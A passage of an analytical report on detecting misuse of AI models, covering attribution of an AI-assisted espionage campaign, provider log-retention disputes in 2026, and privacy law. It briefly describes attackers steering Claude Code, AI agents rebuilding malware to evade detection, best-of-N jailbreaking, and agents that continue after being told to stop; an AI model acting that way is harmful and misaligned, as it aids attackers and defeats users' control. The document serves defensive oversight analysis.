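Klein also gave CyberScoop some of the reasons for blaming China. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state actors, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. It mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed inactive on a Chinese holiday. The working hours are weak evidence, since much of East Asia keeps similar hours. The overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but Klein did not describe it, and said he could not reveal everything that pointed to China.

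Klein described Claude as less autonomous than the headlines suggested. People had built the framework that directed Claude, and he called that framework the hardest part of the system. He estimated that without Claude, the campaign would have needed a team of about ten. Some of the exaggeration evidently came from news coverage. CyberScoop wrote that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of break-ins.

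Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could build their own. She suggested that they wanted to be noticed. They may have, or they may just have wanted the best coding agent available. Her point that American models are closely watched matters more for judging threat reports, because the most cautious state actors may use private models and never appear in an American company's logs.

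Guru and colleagues later added some details, writing in June 2026 that the group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. This answers part of Easterly's question about how the system worked, but not her questions about errors and human intervention. Their report also comes from Anthropic, and presumably from the same logs as the earlier one, so it isn't independent confirmation. The maximum risk score they gave GTG-1002 is also Anthropic's own judgement.

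Other evidence makes the campaign more plausible. Researchers at New York University had already built a similar framework that automated much of a ransomware attack. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a suspected Chinese actor that used the agent frameworks Hexstrike and Strix against a Japanese technology company. Such attacks are now hard to dismiss as far-fetched, but this evidence doesn't verify the 80–90% figure for Claude's share of the work or show that Anthropic blamed the right group.

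### What outside confirmation adds

Outside confirmation often covers only part of a case. The FBI and a law firm issued public warnings about "False Witness", a scam in which ChatGPT users posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier frauds. The warnings support OpenAI's finding that the scam existed, but not the scammers' claims about their earnings. Anyone can look up the Sputnik Africa post that matched Claude's output, but only Anthropic can see the output, so readers have to trust Anthropic that the two match.

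Anthropic's account of GTG-20006, the Russian espionage actor that attacked hotel guests, is much better supported. Microsoft published its own account on 31 July 2026, about six weeks before Anthropic did. Microsoft credits ReliaQuest with describing part of the activity on 23 July.

Anthropic's and Microsoft's accounts agree on small details as well as the general method. Both describe attackers who redirected hotel guests' internet traffic and showed them fake updates or repair instructions. Anthropic lists a malware program called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found one that registers itself on a victim's computer as "Cloud Sync Service". Both companies also found malware that stops security software from receiving new detection signatures. It is very unlikely that the companies made all of this up or that their accounts match by chance.

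Each company's evidence also helps explain the other's. Microsoft did not yet know how the attackers had got into the hotel networks, but it suspected that they had access to shared services because many of the networks used similar equipment. Anthropic reports that the actor used compromised administrator credentials at three or more companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft also analysed a script with comments explaining how it avoided particular Microsoft detections. This fits Anthropic's account of AI agents that rebuilt malware until no product detected it, though it doesn't prove that the agents worked without human help.

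The two accounts are not fully independent. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for collaborating on the investigation, and Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. Their agreement about who was responsible may therefore reflect a single judgement. Microsoft also says AI supported a significant portion of the operations, but it may have learned some of this from the AI companies. The evidence is strongest for the attacks, because they left traces on computers and networks that Anthropic does not control.

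This case could help estimate Anthropic's recall if the companies said who found the actor first. It would count as a find if Anthropic had already identified the accounts when it heard from Microsoft, and as a miss if it had not.

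## How long to keep logs, and who should hold them

When a journalist or another company exposes an operation, an AI company needs to still have the conversations to check whether its own models were used. In 2026, AI companies and some of their largest customers argued openly about how long to keep conversations and who should hold them.

### The argument for keeping conversations

In June 2026 Anthropic began to require business customers to let it store their conversations with its most capable models. A help page, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, gives the reasons, which amount to four premises:

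1. Some serious misuse shows only across many requests or accounts.
2. Finding it requires the text of past conversations.
3. The text has to remain available for weeks.
4. The AI company has to hold the text and be able to read it.

Hardly anyone disputes that some misuse can be detected only by looking at several requests together, and research on distributed misuse supports this. Anthropic's simplest example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping one gets through. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes the same point and adds that an AI agent can go wrong over the course of a task, for instance by continuing after its user tells it to stop.

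The rule changed things only for businesses with zero data retention (ZDR), while many published cases involve free accounts, fake accounts or resellers, so a critic could object that it targets the wrong people. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says, however, that criminals steal business customers' credentials, and that a provider can't easily detect this without monitoring traffic. The small number of known cases among ZDR customers is also weak evidence that they are safe, because nobody has kept the records needed to find more.

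A company can keep classifier scores, message counts or embeddings instead of text when it is looking for a known harm, but not in most hunts. Those records would be enough to notice an account that had set off the same classifier forty times. Investigators would not have found the Kenyan tweets that way, because they recognised the tweets from the wording of the instructions. Embeddings might have grouped the tweets together, but an investigator can't read an embedding to find out whether there is an innocent explanation.

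Anthropic writes that it needs to store data for a "meaningful period of time", but does not explain in its help page or its later announcement why that period is 30 days. Thirty days is much longer than necessary to catch an attack that ends within three hours, if an automatic detector can catch it at all, but much too short to reconstruct a nine-month campaign like the one against Vietnamese targets.

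The last premise combines three tasks that a company can separate. A customer can store the text, software can analyse it, and the customer's staff can read what the software flags. By September, Anthropic had largely dropped this premise for eligible businesses. But only the provider can compare conversations across all its customers, and a customer responsible for the misuse has no reason to investigate it.

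### What a short window costs a hunt

Suppose a campaign sends the same number of requests every day, and an investigator first suspects it 90 days after it began. If the company deletes conversations after 30 days, the log holds only the last third of the campaign. More generally, if the company keeps conversations for W days and the investigator first suspects the campaign D days after it began, the log holds W/D of the campaign, or all of it if D is smaller than W.

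A third of the evidence may well be enough to discover the campaign. If the operator makes five revealing mistakes at random times during the 90 days, the chance that at least one falls in the last 30 is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%. But it is a poor basis for working out the damage. If the operator attacked a new organisation every three days, the log would cover only about 10 of the 30 victims, and the company might never know to warn the other 20.

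The missing early conversations may also be the most informative, because people often explain at the start what they are trying to do. Deletion continues while the investigator works. If the operator stops on day 90 and the investigator needs ten more days to identify the accounts, only the last 20 days of the campaign remain in the log. Anthropic can keep conversations longer if they are part of a safety investigation, but someone first has to identify them.

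Extending the window brings smaller and smaller gains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the delay before anyone suspects a campaign averages 90 days and follows an exponential distribution, so that short delays are common and very long ones are rare. Across many steady campaigns, a window of W days then holds a share 1 − e^(−W/90) of everything the operators did before the suspicion arose:

| Window | Share of the activity still in the log | Amount of text stored, compared with 30 days |
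|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 28% | 1 |
| 90 days | 63% | 3 times |
| 180 days | 86% | 6 times |
| 365 days | 98% | About 12 times |

Keeping logs for 90 days instead of 30 adds 35 percentage points and means storing two more months of everyone's conversations. Keeping them for 365 days instead of 180 adds only 12 points, but it means storing six more months, and a thief who copied the store would get twice as much.

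The result depends heavily on the average delay. If it were 10 days, a 30-day window would hold 95% of the activity, and there would be little reason to keep logs longer. AI companies have not published this average. Mandiant's overall median of 14 days for network intrusions suggests that 30 days is long enough for many ordinary crimes. In an espionage case with the median delay of 122 days, a 30-day log would hold only about a quarter of the activity.

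A company could also keep the full text for 30 days and short summaries for a year. An investigator with a new suspicion could then search the summaries for accounts that behaved similarly months earlier. The summaries would leave out many details that link accounts, such as an exact prompt template, so the company would have to store those separately.

### What the main providers keep

Anthropic now calls its original version of ZDR "Legacy ZDR" to distinguish it from the newer arrangement described below. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, even under Legacy ZDR the company may keep a session's text for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag the session. That exception is little help to hunters, who are looking for misuse that those systems did not flag.

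Some features also need storage to work, and ZDR does not cover them. Anthropic keeps batch jobs, which customers submit in bulk and collect later, for 29 days. It keeps uploaded files until they expire or someone deletes them.

OpenAI makes a narrower exception. Even under ZDR, it keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for staff to review, because US law requires it to report apparent images of such abuse. For other material, according to its developer guide, ZDR excludes "customer content" from its abuse monitoring logs. Those logs also hold information derived from the content, such as classifier scores, which OpenAI can apparently still keep under ZDR. An investigator could use the scores to find an account that repeatedly came close to a threshold, but would have no conversation to read.

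The table covers consumer plans, business use through an API (the interface a customer's software uses to reach a model) and use through a cloud host. Anthropic has called the Mythos and Fable models "Covered Models" since June 2026.

| Use | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|
| Claude consumer plans | Conversations, under separate consumer terms and with no ZDR option |
| ChatGPT consumer plans | Conversations, depending on the user's data settings and with no ZDR option |
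| Claude Enterprise chats | Conversations, for a period the customer sets, unless a user deletes them sooner |
| Claude API, Covered Models | Conversations for at least 30 days, and longer for safety investigations or legal reasons |
| Claude API, Legacy ZDR | No conversations, except flagged sessions for up to two years |
| Covered Models through Amazon's cloud | Conversations for up to 30 days, though some customers have ZDR until 31 December 2026 |
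| OpenAI API, default | Prompts, answers and classifier scores for up to 30 days, and longer for legal reasons or to prevent harm |
| OpenAI API, saved conversations | Conversations until the customer deletes them |
| OpenAI API, ZDR | No conversations, except images that may show child sexual abuse |

Anthropic's documentation is unclear about whether the company keeps API data from older models. It says the company does not keep prompts and outputs by default, except for Covered Models, but it also calls 30-day retention "standard".

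The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's new system does not change consumer plans. Anthropic's changes didn't alter its consumer plans either. The 2026 dispute therefore did not affect searches for people such as the Iranian spyware developer, who used free accounts.

### The dispute of 2026

Anthropic's rule took effect on 9 June, with the release of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with extra safeguards. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) had to accept 30 days of storage to use the new models, but they could do so in one workspace and keep ZDR in the others. Anthropic promised that its employees could read a conversation only if it was flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would use software that prevented copying,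 and a tamper-proof log would record each access.

Customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, got conflicting accounts of where their data would go. Anthropic said on its help page that conversations on Bedrock, the AWS service that hosts AI models, would stay in the customer's AWS environment. But AWS warned in its launch announcement that the data would leave "AWS's data and security boundary", according to a quotation TomAnthony posted on a web forum in *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*.

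Both models were soon unavailable on Bedrock. InfoQ (2026) reports that on 12 June Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw them from all users, citing a US export control directive. InfoQ advised customers who had turned on data sharing during those three days to restore zero retention. Fable 5 has since returned to Bedrock. In its European documentation, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS now states that it stores and processes the conversations itself and does not share them with the companies that make the models.

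Some customers supported the rule, and *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* reproduces statements from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe praising it. Others, especially in regulated industries, told Anthropic they found it difficult to use a model on these terms. Their objections would apply even if Anthropic's security were perfect, because a company that lets another firm store its data may have to notify all its own customers and change its contracts. It may also hold privileged legal documents or drug safety reports that only certain people are allowed to see.

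On 19 August, OpenAI promised to keep offering ZDR on its most capable models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The company noted that some other providers required customers to let them keep sensitive content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) made the comparison with Anthropic explicit.

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. It had designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including a group of large US banks. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, eight members of that group spent months working with Anthropic on who should hold the data and the keys, and when a person may look at the data. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing,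 2026) described the announcement as a retreat after pushback from customers.

Anthropic retreated only partly. Its *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default minimum, and the company applied that minimum to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. But until EFS was ready, it offered eligible customers ZDR on the Fable models for their own internal applications. Anthropic had argued in June that it needed stored conversations to detect serious misuse of these models, and it now agreed to do without them for several months. It could reasonably reply that it was choosing customers it trusted and could withdraw the offer if they misused it, but it would then be conceding that the need for storage depends on the customer as well as the model.

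EFS entered public beta in November. Eligible Bedrock customers have zero data retention until the end of December, after which AWS will keep their traffic for up to 30 days. AWS says there are plans to let these customers use their own storage and encryption keys.

### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's system adds a check across several interactions to the checks it already runs on each one:

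1. A customer's software sends a request, and OpenAI's existing safety systems evaluate it.
2. The conversation goes into storage that the customer controls. In a second version, OpenAI provides the storage and the customer controls the encryption keys.
3. Automated systems examine related interactions together.
4. If they detect a risk, OpenAI learns its category and severity but doesn't see the conversation. The customer receives a full alert.
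5. OpenAI decides whether to restrict the customer, who can share the conversation voluntarily in order to appeal.

In the second version, OpenAI's staff have no copy of the keys and can't read even flagged conversations. The encryption protects customers from curious employees and from thieves who copy the storage. But customers still have to trust OpenAI's software, because it has to read the text to analyse it.

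The developer guide appears to describe the second version, under the name Private Retention. OpenAI can tell a customer in writing that a certain model is no longer available to them with ZDR, and then store that customer's conversations in encrypted form, without human review unless the law requires it. For at least one interface under this policy, OpenAI may keep flagged content and "a sample of requests". Sampling saves storage but, as with Clio, it can miss rare misuse altogether.

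### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic's design also separates storage from analysis:

1. The customer sets up storage in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys and access rules.
2. Claude answers requests, and the conversations go to that storage. Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copy after the transfer.
3. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials.
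4. When they detect something, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers.
5. The customer's security staff retrieve the case and investigate it using the stored conversations.

Customers can separately choose to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Pogorelec (2026) adds in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that on Bedrock and on Google's own version of the service, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves that company's environment.

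The two designs differ mainly in who learns of a problem. OpenAI always receives at least a category and a severity. In its announcement, Anthropic writes that flags go directly to the customer but doesn't say whether it also receives a signal.

The promise to keep no copy also seems to conflict with Anthropic's documentation, where the company reserves the right to keep flagged sessions for up to two years "regardless of arrangement" and makes no exception for EFS. If this rule applies to EFS, Anthropic would still have some evidence in the most serious cases, but customers would have less privacy than they would expect from the announcement.

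### Whether anyone can test a new suspicion

A hunt needs someone who can take an idea that nobody had last month, search last month's conversations for it, and read some of the results. The companies' documents give only part of the answer:

| Arrangement | New search of old conversations | Who can read the results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day storage | Probably possible | Approved Anthropic reviewers, under conditions |
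| Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's announcement does not mention it | The customer |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Probably possible for the customer; Anthropic does not say whether it can run one | The customer |

Anthropic says it wants to look for patterns across many requests in its own 30-day store. An investigator could probably write an automated test for a suspected misuse, run it over the stored conversations and read the ones it flagged. But Anthropic doesn't specify whether a test written for one investigation counts as part of its "automated trust and safety systems". If only the permanent detectors count, investigators can't read the conversations those detectors missed, which would rule out most hunts.

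Since June, Anthropic has loosened its wording on when staff may read stored conversations. The original help page allowed access only after a flag or at the customer's request. The later version, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, states that staff can't read conversations by default and gives a flag as one "example" of when reviewers may. This could allow searches for new kinds of misuse, but customers can't tell what the other reasons for access might be.

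Both newer designs run automated detectors, which the companies can presumably update. An updated detector could catch a new tactic from that day on. To find out whether anyone had used the tactic earlier, the company would have to rerun the detector over conversations it had already checked. Neither company's announcement describes doing this, and neither does Anthropic's detailed storage documentation. OpenAI refers customers to a white paper for further technical detail.

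Even if the companies can rerun a detector, their investigators can no longer read the conversations it flags. In the invented case of the fake landlords, someone had to read 400 accounts to rule out innocent explanations. With Private Safety Processing, an OpenAI investigator might learn only that several customers had medium-severity fraud alerts. The investigator could not pick out a repeated sentence and search for it elsewhere.

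It is also unclear how far the detectors can compare activity across customers. Anthropic argues that detection has to connect activity "across time and accounts", but those accounts could all belong to one company. If each customer's conversations are stored separately and the detectors examine one store at a time, they would miss a scheme spread thinly over many businesses. A detector could avoid this by sending a coded fingerprint of each suspicious prompt template to a central list, but neither announcement mentions such a system.

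It is also harder to turn a discovery into a rule. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not train its classifiers on conversations under EFS. If a customer discovered a new tactic, Anthropic would have to learn about it from the customer and then write artificial examples to train on.

### Customers who search their own logs

Business customers can do some of this searching themselves, and in some ways they are better placed to do it than the provider. A bank that suspects a stolen key can ask the employee whether the work was theirs and find out which projects involve security testing.

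Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API* describes a tool that lets administrators of Claude Enterprise download records of activity, chats and files. The activity records go back six years. Transcripts of sessions on employees' own computers, including those in Claude Code, are also kept for six years unless the customer sets a different period. A customer that keeps the default could search about 73 times as far back as a 30-day window allows. Anthropic does not say in its documentation whether its own investigators may search these transcripts.

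The records do not include local sessions under ZDR. For customers who build software on Claude through the API, Anthropic supplies records of events such as file downloads, but not the prompts or answers. These customers have to log the conversations themselves, which Microsoft's customers can also do.

EFS could fill part of that gap, since customers hold the conversations and can presumably search them for anything. The Stack reports that customers can apply their own retention policies, so a cautious company might keep conversations for a year. How much this helps depends on whether the customer has staff with time to search. A large bank employs threat hunters, but a small software firm may have nobody who reads the alerts.

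A customer also has weaker reasons to tell anyone what it finds. It will want to stop an employee who misuses Claude, but it may prefer to keep the matter quiet. OpenAI lets customers choose whether to share information, and Anthropic writes that the customer's staff take over once they receive a flag. If several companies discover the same tactic and tell nobody, the provider can't warn its other customers.

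### When the customer is the offender

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the offender is a thief with a stolen key or a dishonest employee, but it fails when the customer runs the scheme. If the studio behind the fake dating apps had used EFS, a Safety Case about its personas would have gone to the studio.

The companies have several defences against this. They offer the new arrangements only to customers they consider eligible, which should exclude most fraudulent accounts. Real-time classifiers still screen each request. OpenAI would also learn the category and severity of each alert, so it could cut off a customer that ignored a series of serious ones. This is an important advantage over a design that alerts only the customer, though OpenAI would have to act on very little evidence.

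OpenAI also has a stronger measure called Safety Retention. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can declare a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer, then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag. But it must first notify the customer in writing. The notice lets an honest business cooperate when one of its users is misusing the model, but it also alerts a dishonest business that it is under suspicion, and that business can then take its work elsewhere. Safety Retention also can't recover conversations from before the notice, and it covers only flagged material, so it is of little use for discovering a new tactic.

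A customer that controls the storage might delete the evidence. Anthropic's announcement does not explain what happens if conversations disappear before the automated systems analyse them, or if a customer withdraws access during an investigation. A provider could require customers to store conversations for 30 days in a form that nobody can alter, and suspend the service if its software loses access. The provider would still need a way to obtain the text when it had strong grounds for suspicion, perhaps with an outside reviewer's approval.

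If a cloud host keeps the conversations, as AWS does on Bedrock, a dishonest customer can't delete them and Anthropic's staff can't browse them. But AWS sees only the conversations on its own service. Its documentation describes automated detection, and someone at AWS who wanted to search for new kinds of misuse would need the authority to read customers' conversations and the knowledge Anthropic's investigators have gained from earlier cases.

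The most difficult customers are honest businesses that give other people access to Claude. The biology platform's scientists regained access through partners with ZDR, and checking those partners would have revealed little about the scientists. Anthropic's temporary ZDR offer limits this risk because it is mainly for customers' internal applications, but some products built on Claude can extend it to their own eligible business customers. Anthropic is also working to support third-party products under EFS. Each additional business between Anthropic and the user makes it less likely that whoever receives an alert knows who typed the request.

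## Privacy and legal limits on keeping and reading conversations

A reviewer who receives an alert may have to read a user's conversation to interpret the alert. The user has often done nothing wrong and may never learn that someone read the conversation. European law restricts this reading, while US law mainly restricts who the company may then share the text with.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they would hesitate to tell a friend. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) describes users who treat a chatbot as "diary, therapist, and lawyer at once". Therapists and lawyers owe their clients confidentiality, but a chatbot company's obligations to its users come mostly from its own terms and general privacy law.

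A hunt makes this worse because it can begin without suspicion of any particular person. Even on the favourable assumptions used earlier, staff would read the conversations of about five innocent people for each misuser. Users can't protect themselves by obeying the rules, because nobody can know what will look odd to a hunter next month. A crime novelist, a nurse and a woman hiding from a violent husband may all ask questions that resemble a poisoner's or a stalker's.

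Storing conversations also endangers people whom investigators never look at, because thieves can copy the records and courts can demand them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes an arson prosecution in which the US government cited the defendant's questions to ChatGPT, including one about who is at fault when a cigarette starts a fire. The company may also find new uses for the records, or sell itself to a buyer that does. And people who expect someone to read their conversations may stop asking about a symptom or a debt, which is a loss even if nobody reads them.

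### What the replies leave open

The usual answer to privacy concerns is that very few people can read the stored conversations. Anthropic restricts access to its 30-day store to a small group of approved reviewers, and offers eligible organisations their own encryption keys and a log of who has had access. These measures protect well against curious employees but not against court orders, and the company still decides what is serious enough to justify reading a conversation.

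A tamper-proof record of each access discourages snooping, but it shows only that a reviewer opened a conversation, not whether the reviewer had a good reason. An outside auditor could check a sample of the reasons. The company could also tell people afterwards that someone had read their conversations and found nothing, though doing so too soon would warn the guilty.

Automated reading reduces the privacy objection. Most people would mind a program reading their conversations less than a person doing so, and tools such as Clio can remove nearly all private detail before anyone sees a result. But someone has to read the original text before banning an account, so a false alarm exposes an innocent user's conversation to another person. A system that can search everyone's conversations for discussion of biological weapons could also search them for mentions of abortion or for political jokes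 if a government demanded it. Deleting conversations rules this out in a way that limits on current staff can't, as long as no court forbids deletion.

### An open-ended search under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. A company that wanted to search stored conversations for unknown kinds of misuse would have to defend five premises:

1. It told users of a specific purpose that covers the search.
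2. It uses no more data than that purpose requires.
3. It keeps the data no longer than that purpose requires.
4. Its interest in searching outweighs the interests of the people whose conversations it searches.
5. A separate exception covers any sensitive data.

*Purpose limitation* requires a company to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use it in ways incompatible with them. In 2013 the EU's data protection regulators gave "IT-security purposes" as an example of a purpose usually too vague without more detail. "Trust and safety" seems just as vague. A hunter can't specify the tactic in advance, but can specify the harm, such as fraud against tenants or fake political activity. The rule would probably allow a search for the fake landlords described earlier, but not a search for anything interesting.

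*Data minimisation* limits the company to data that is necessary for the purpose, so the order of the work matters. An investigator who runs a narrow query, then has a model summarise the results, then reads only what still looks suspicious can justify each step by what the previous one failed to settle, but an investigator who starts by browsing has no such justification. The company would also have to show that scores or embeddings would not be enough. They were not enough for the Kenyan tweets, but they will be for some other harms.

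The principle of *storage limitation* does not set a fixed number of days, so a company has to justify the period it chooses. The best justification would be figures showing how long it usually takes to discover misuse. Without them, a 30-day period looks arbitrary.

Under the GDPR, a company can rely on *legitimate interests* to search stored conversations if it has a lawful interest, the search is necessary for that interest, and users' rights do not override it. The GDPR's recitals recognize preventing fraud and protecting networks as legitimate interests. Whether users' rights override the company's interest depends partly on what users reasonably expect. Most people probably expect a chatbot company to scan for abuse by machine, but far fewer expect an employee to read a conversation about their marriage because it fell into an unusual cluster.

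Sensitive data is the hardest problem. The GDPR bans the use of data about health, religion, political opinions, sex life and several other subjects unless a listed exception applies, and a company's legitimate interest is not on the list. In a 2023 case against Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set, even if the company didn't want the sensitive part. Any large collection of chats includes information about users' illnesses and political opinions. A national law could permit searches that serve a substantial public interest. A company might also ask users for explicit consent, but a misuser could refuse.

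The same problem affects the ordinary running of a chatbot, which has to process a question about an illness to answer it. Regulators therefore have a reason to look for a workable reading of the ban. Until a court rules on this kind of search, conducting one in Europe with a written hypothesis and staged reading is defensible but still legally risky.

### When the AI company works for another business

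A business that builds a service on Claude or ChatGPT is normally the *controller* of its users' data, meaning that it decides why and how to use the data. The AI company is its *processor* and may use the data only on the business's documented instructions. If the AI company searches conversations for its own purposes, it is acting outside that role. Article 28 of the GDPR treats a processor that sets its own purposes as a controller for that use, so the AI company must address all five premises itself.

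The business also needs a lawful reason to let the AI company use the conversations, and its privacy notice has to tell people about this use. A patient who writes to a clinic's chatbot may never have heard of the AI company that supplies its model. This is one reason regulated customers objected to Anthropic's 30-day rule.

Anthropic's newer arrangement, in which the customer holds the conversations and the customer's staff investigate alerts, fits the processor's role better because the customer decides to search its own records for its own protection. But it makes hunting for misuse harder, because a processor that follows each customer's separate instructions has little freedom to compare one customer's conversations with another's.

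### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will require systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for ranking job applicants, to record events automatically. Their makers and users will have to keep those logs for at least six months. The Act has separate rules for the large models behind chatbots, and a general chatbot is not high-risk merely because someone could misuse it. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, so in late 2026 they do not yet require any chatbot company to keep records.

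EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models already apply, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks serious enough to affect the whole EU market, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A serious incident leads to a death; serious damage to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights law.

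A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details for companies that sign it. They monitor their models after release, and the code suggests privacy-preserving logging as one way to do so. They send a first report within a deadline that depends on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
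| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, such as theft of its weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious damage to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

Neither the Act nor the code requires a company to keep every conversation or to search conversations for misuse. A company could cite its duty to assess systemic risk to justify searching, but it would still have to comply with the GDPR. The reporting deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, so a company that never searches will seldom miss one. A fake news network with no readers would not have to be reported.

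### When US law allows disclosure

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what companies that carry or store communications for the public may disclose. It doesn't stop a provider from reading or searching what its own service stores. It can, however, restrict whom investigators show their findings to.

| Route | What the provider may or must do | How well it suits a hunt |
|---|---|---|
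| Emergency | May give content to a government body if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay | Suits a planned attack, but not a slow weapons programme |
| Protection of the provider | May disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property | May suit stolen accounts or the copying of a model |
| Accidental discovery | May give police content that it obtained inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime | Suits it badly, since a hunter searches on purpose |
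| Consent | May disclose with the lawful consent of a party to the communication | Depends on whether courts accept general terms of service as consent |
| Warrant | Must give police the content that the warrant covers | Has nothing to do with what the provider was looking for |
| Child sexual abuse | Must report apparent material to a national clearing house | Applies once the provider knows of it |

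The Act protects account details and network addresses less strictly than content, and a provider can generally share them with other companies. A provider can therefore probably share a list of domains more easily than the prompts that revealed them. According to slides from Stanford's CS 152 course, users can sue a provider for wrongful disclosure, but relying in good faith on a warrant is a defence.

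Congress wrote the Act long before chatbots existed, but Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it covers them. For over 20 years, US courts have treated data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though no person is at the other end, and they have treated search queries as content. A prompt is much like a query, and the model's answer is content too. An investigator from the Department of Homeland Security relied on the Act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI, though Pfefferkorn admits that the investigator may simply have copied the wording from an older application for emails.

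Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* similarly concludes that the Act probably prevents people in civil lawsuits from subpoenaing a subscriber's chats from the provider. They would have to ask the subscriber instead.

A California appeals court has cast doubt on this protection, reasoning that the Stored Communications Act did not protect content on social media services whose operators could also use that content for their own business. *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* (Pell and Salgado, 2024) condemned the ruling, and the state's supreme court later took up the case. If the reasoning survived review and other courts adopted it, a chatbot company that gave itself broad rights to use conversations could weaken its users' legal protection. Reading conversations only for safety might not have that effect, but a company would be wise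 to keep such reading separate from training and marketing.

Police can also use a company's own tools to run something very like a hunt. In the OpenAI case, investigators knew a prompt and its answer but not who had typed it, and OpenAI found the account. Pfefferkorn fears *reverse prompt warrants*, which would demand every account that had entered a certain prompt. She compares them to geofence warrants, which ask for everyone who was near a certain place. Geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants that Google received, until Google changed how it stored location data and could no longer comply. An AI company that wants to hunt can't copy that solution, because hunting requires the same ability to search by prompt.

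In June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided a geofence case, *Chatrie v. United States*. Suarez and Mieczkowski write that the decision, which never mentions AI, weakens the government's claim that people give up their privacy by typing into a company's system.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. They wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence that it reproduced their articles. In January 2025 they complained to the court that OpenAI was deleting some of that evidence.

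On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete. The order had no end date and covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to erase. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, arguing that it already had tens of billions of conversations and the deleted ones would add little. Wang refused three days later (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). She had earlier asked what would happen if someone used ChatGPT to get around the New York Times paywall, heard about the lawsuit and deleted the chats. If such people deleted more than others did, the remaining conversations would not be a fair sample.

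*OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that district judge Sidney Stein left the preservation order in place on 26 June. He thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had been infringing copyright. Misuse investigators face the same bias, since careful operators leave less behind. But the order covered a very large number of people with no connection to the case. OpenAI's objection, filed in June in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), called it "sweeping, unprecedented" and a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of users.

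OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) records the terms both sides agreed to. OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved, with no end date, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving the logs of accounts linked to dozens of websites the publishers had named. A European who deleted a chat in June 2025 may therefore have had it stored for months because of an American lawsuit.

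The court also ordered OpenAI to hand over conversations. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that Stein upheld an order for 20 million of them in January 2026. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, this sample came from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024 and left out deleted ones, so it did not include the chats that OpenAI had saved under the 2025 order. In March, Wang ordered two more sets of 78 million and 10 million logs, as quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows such cases. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter against reproducing protected text.

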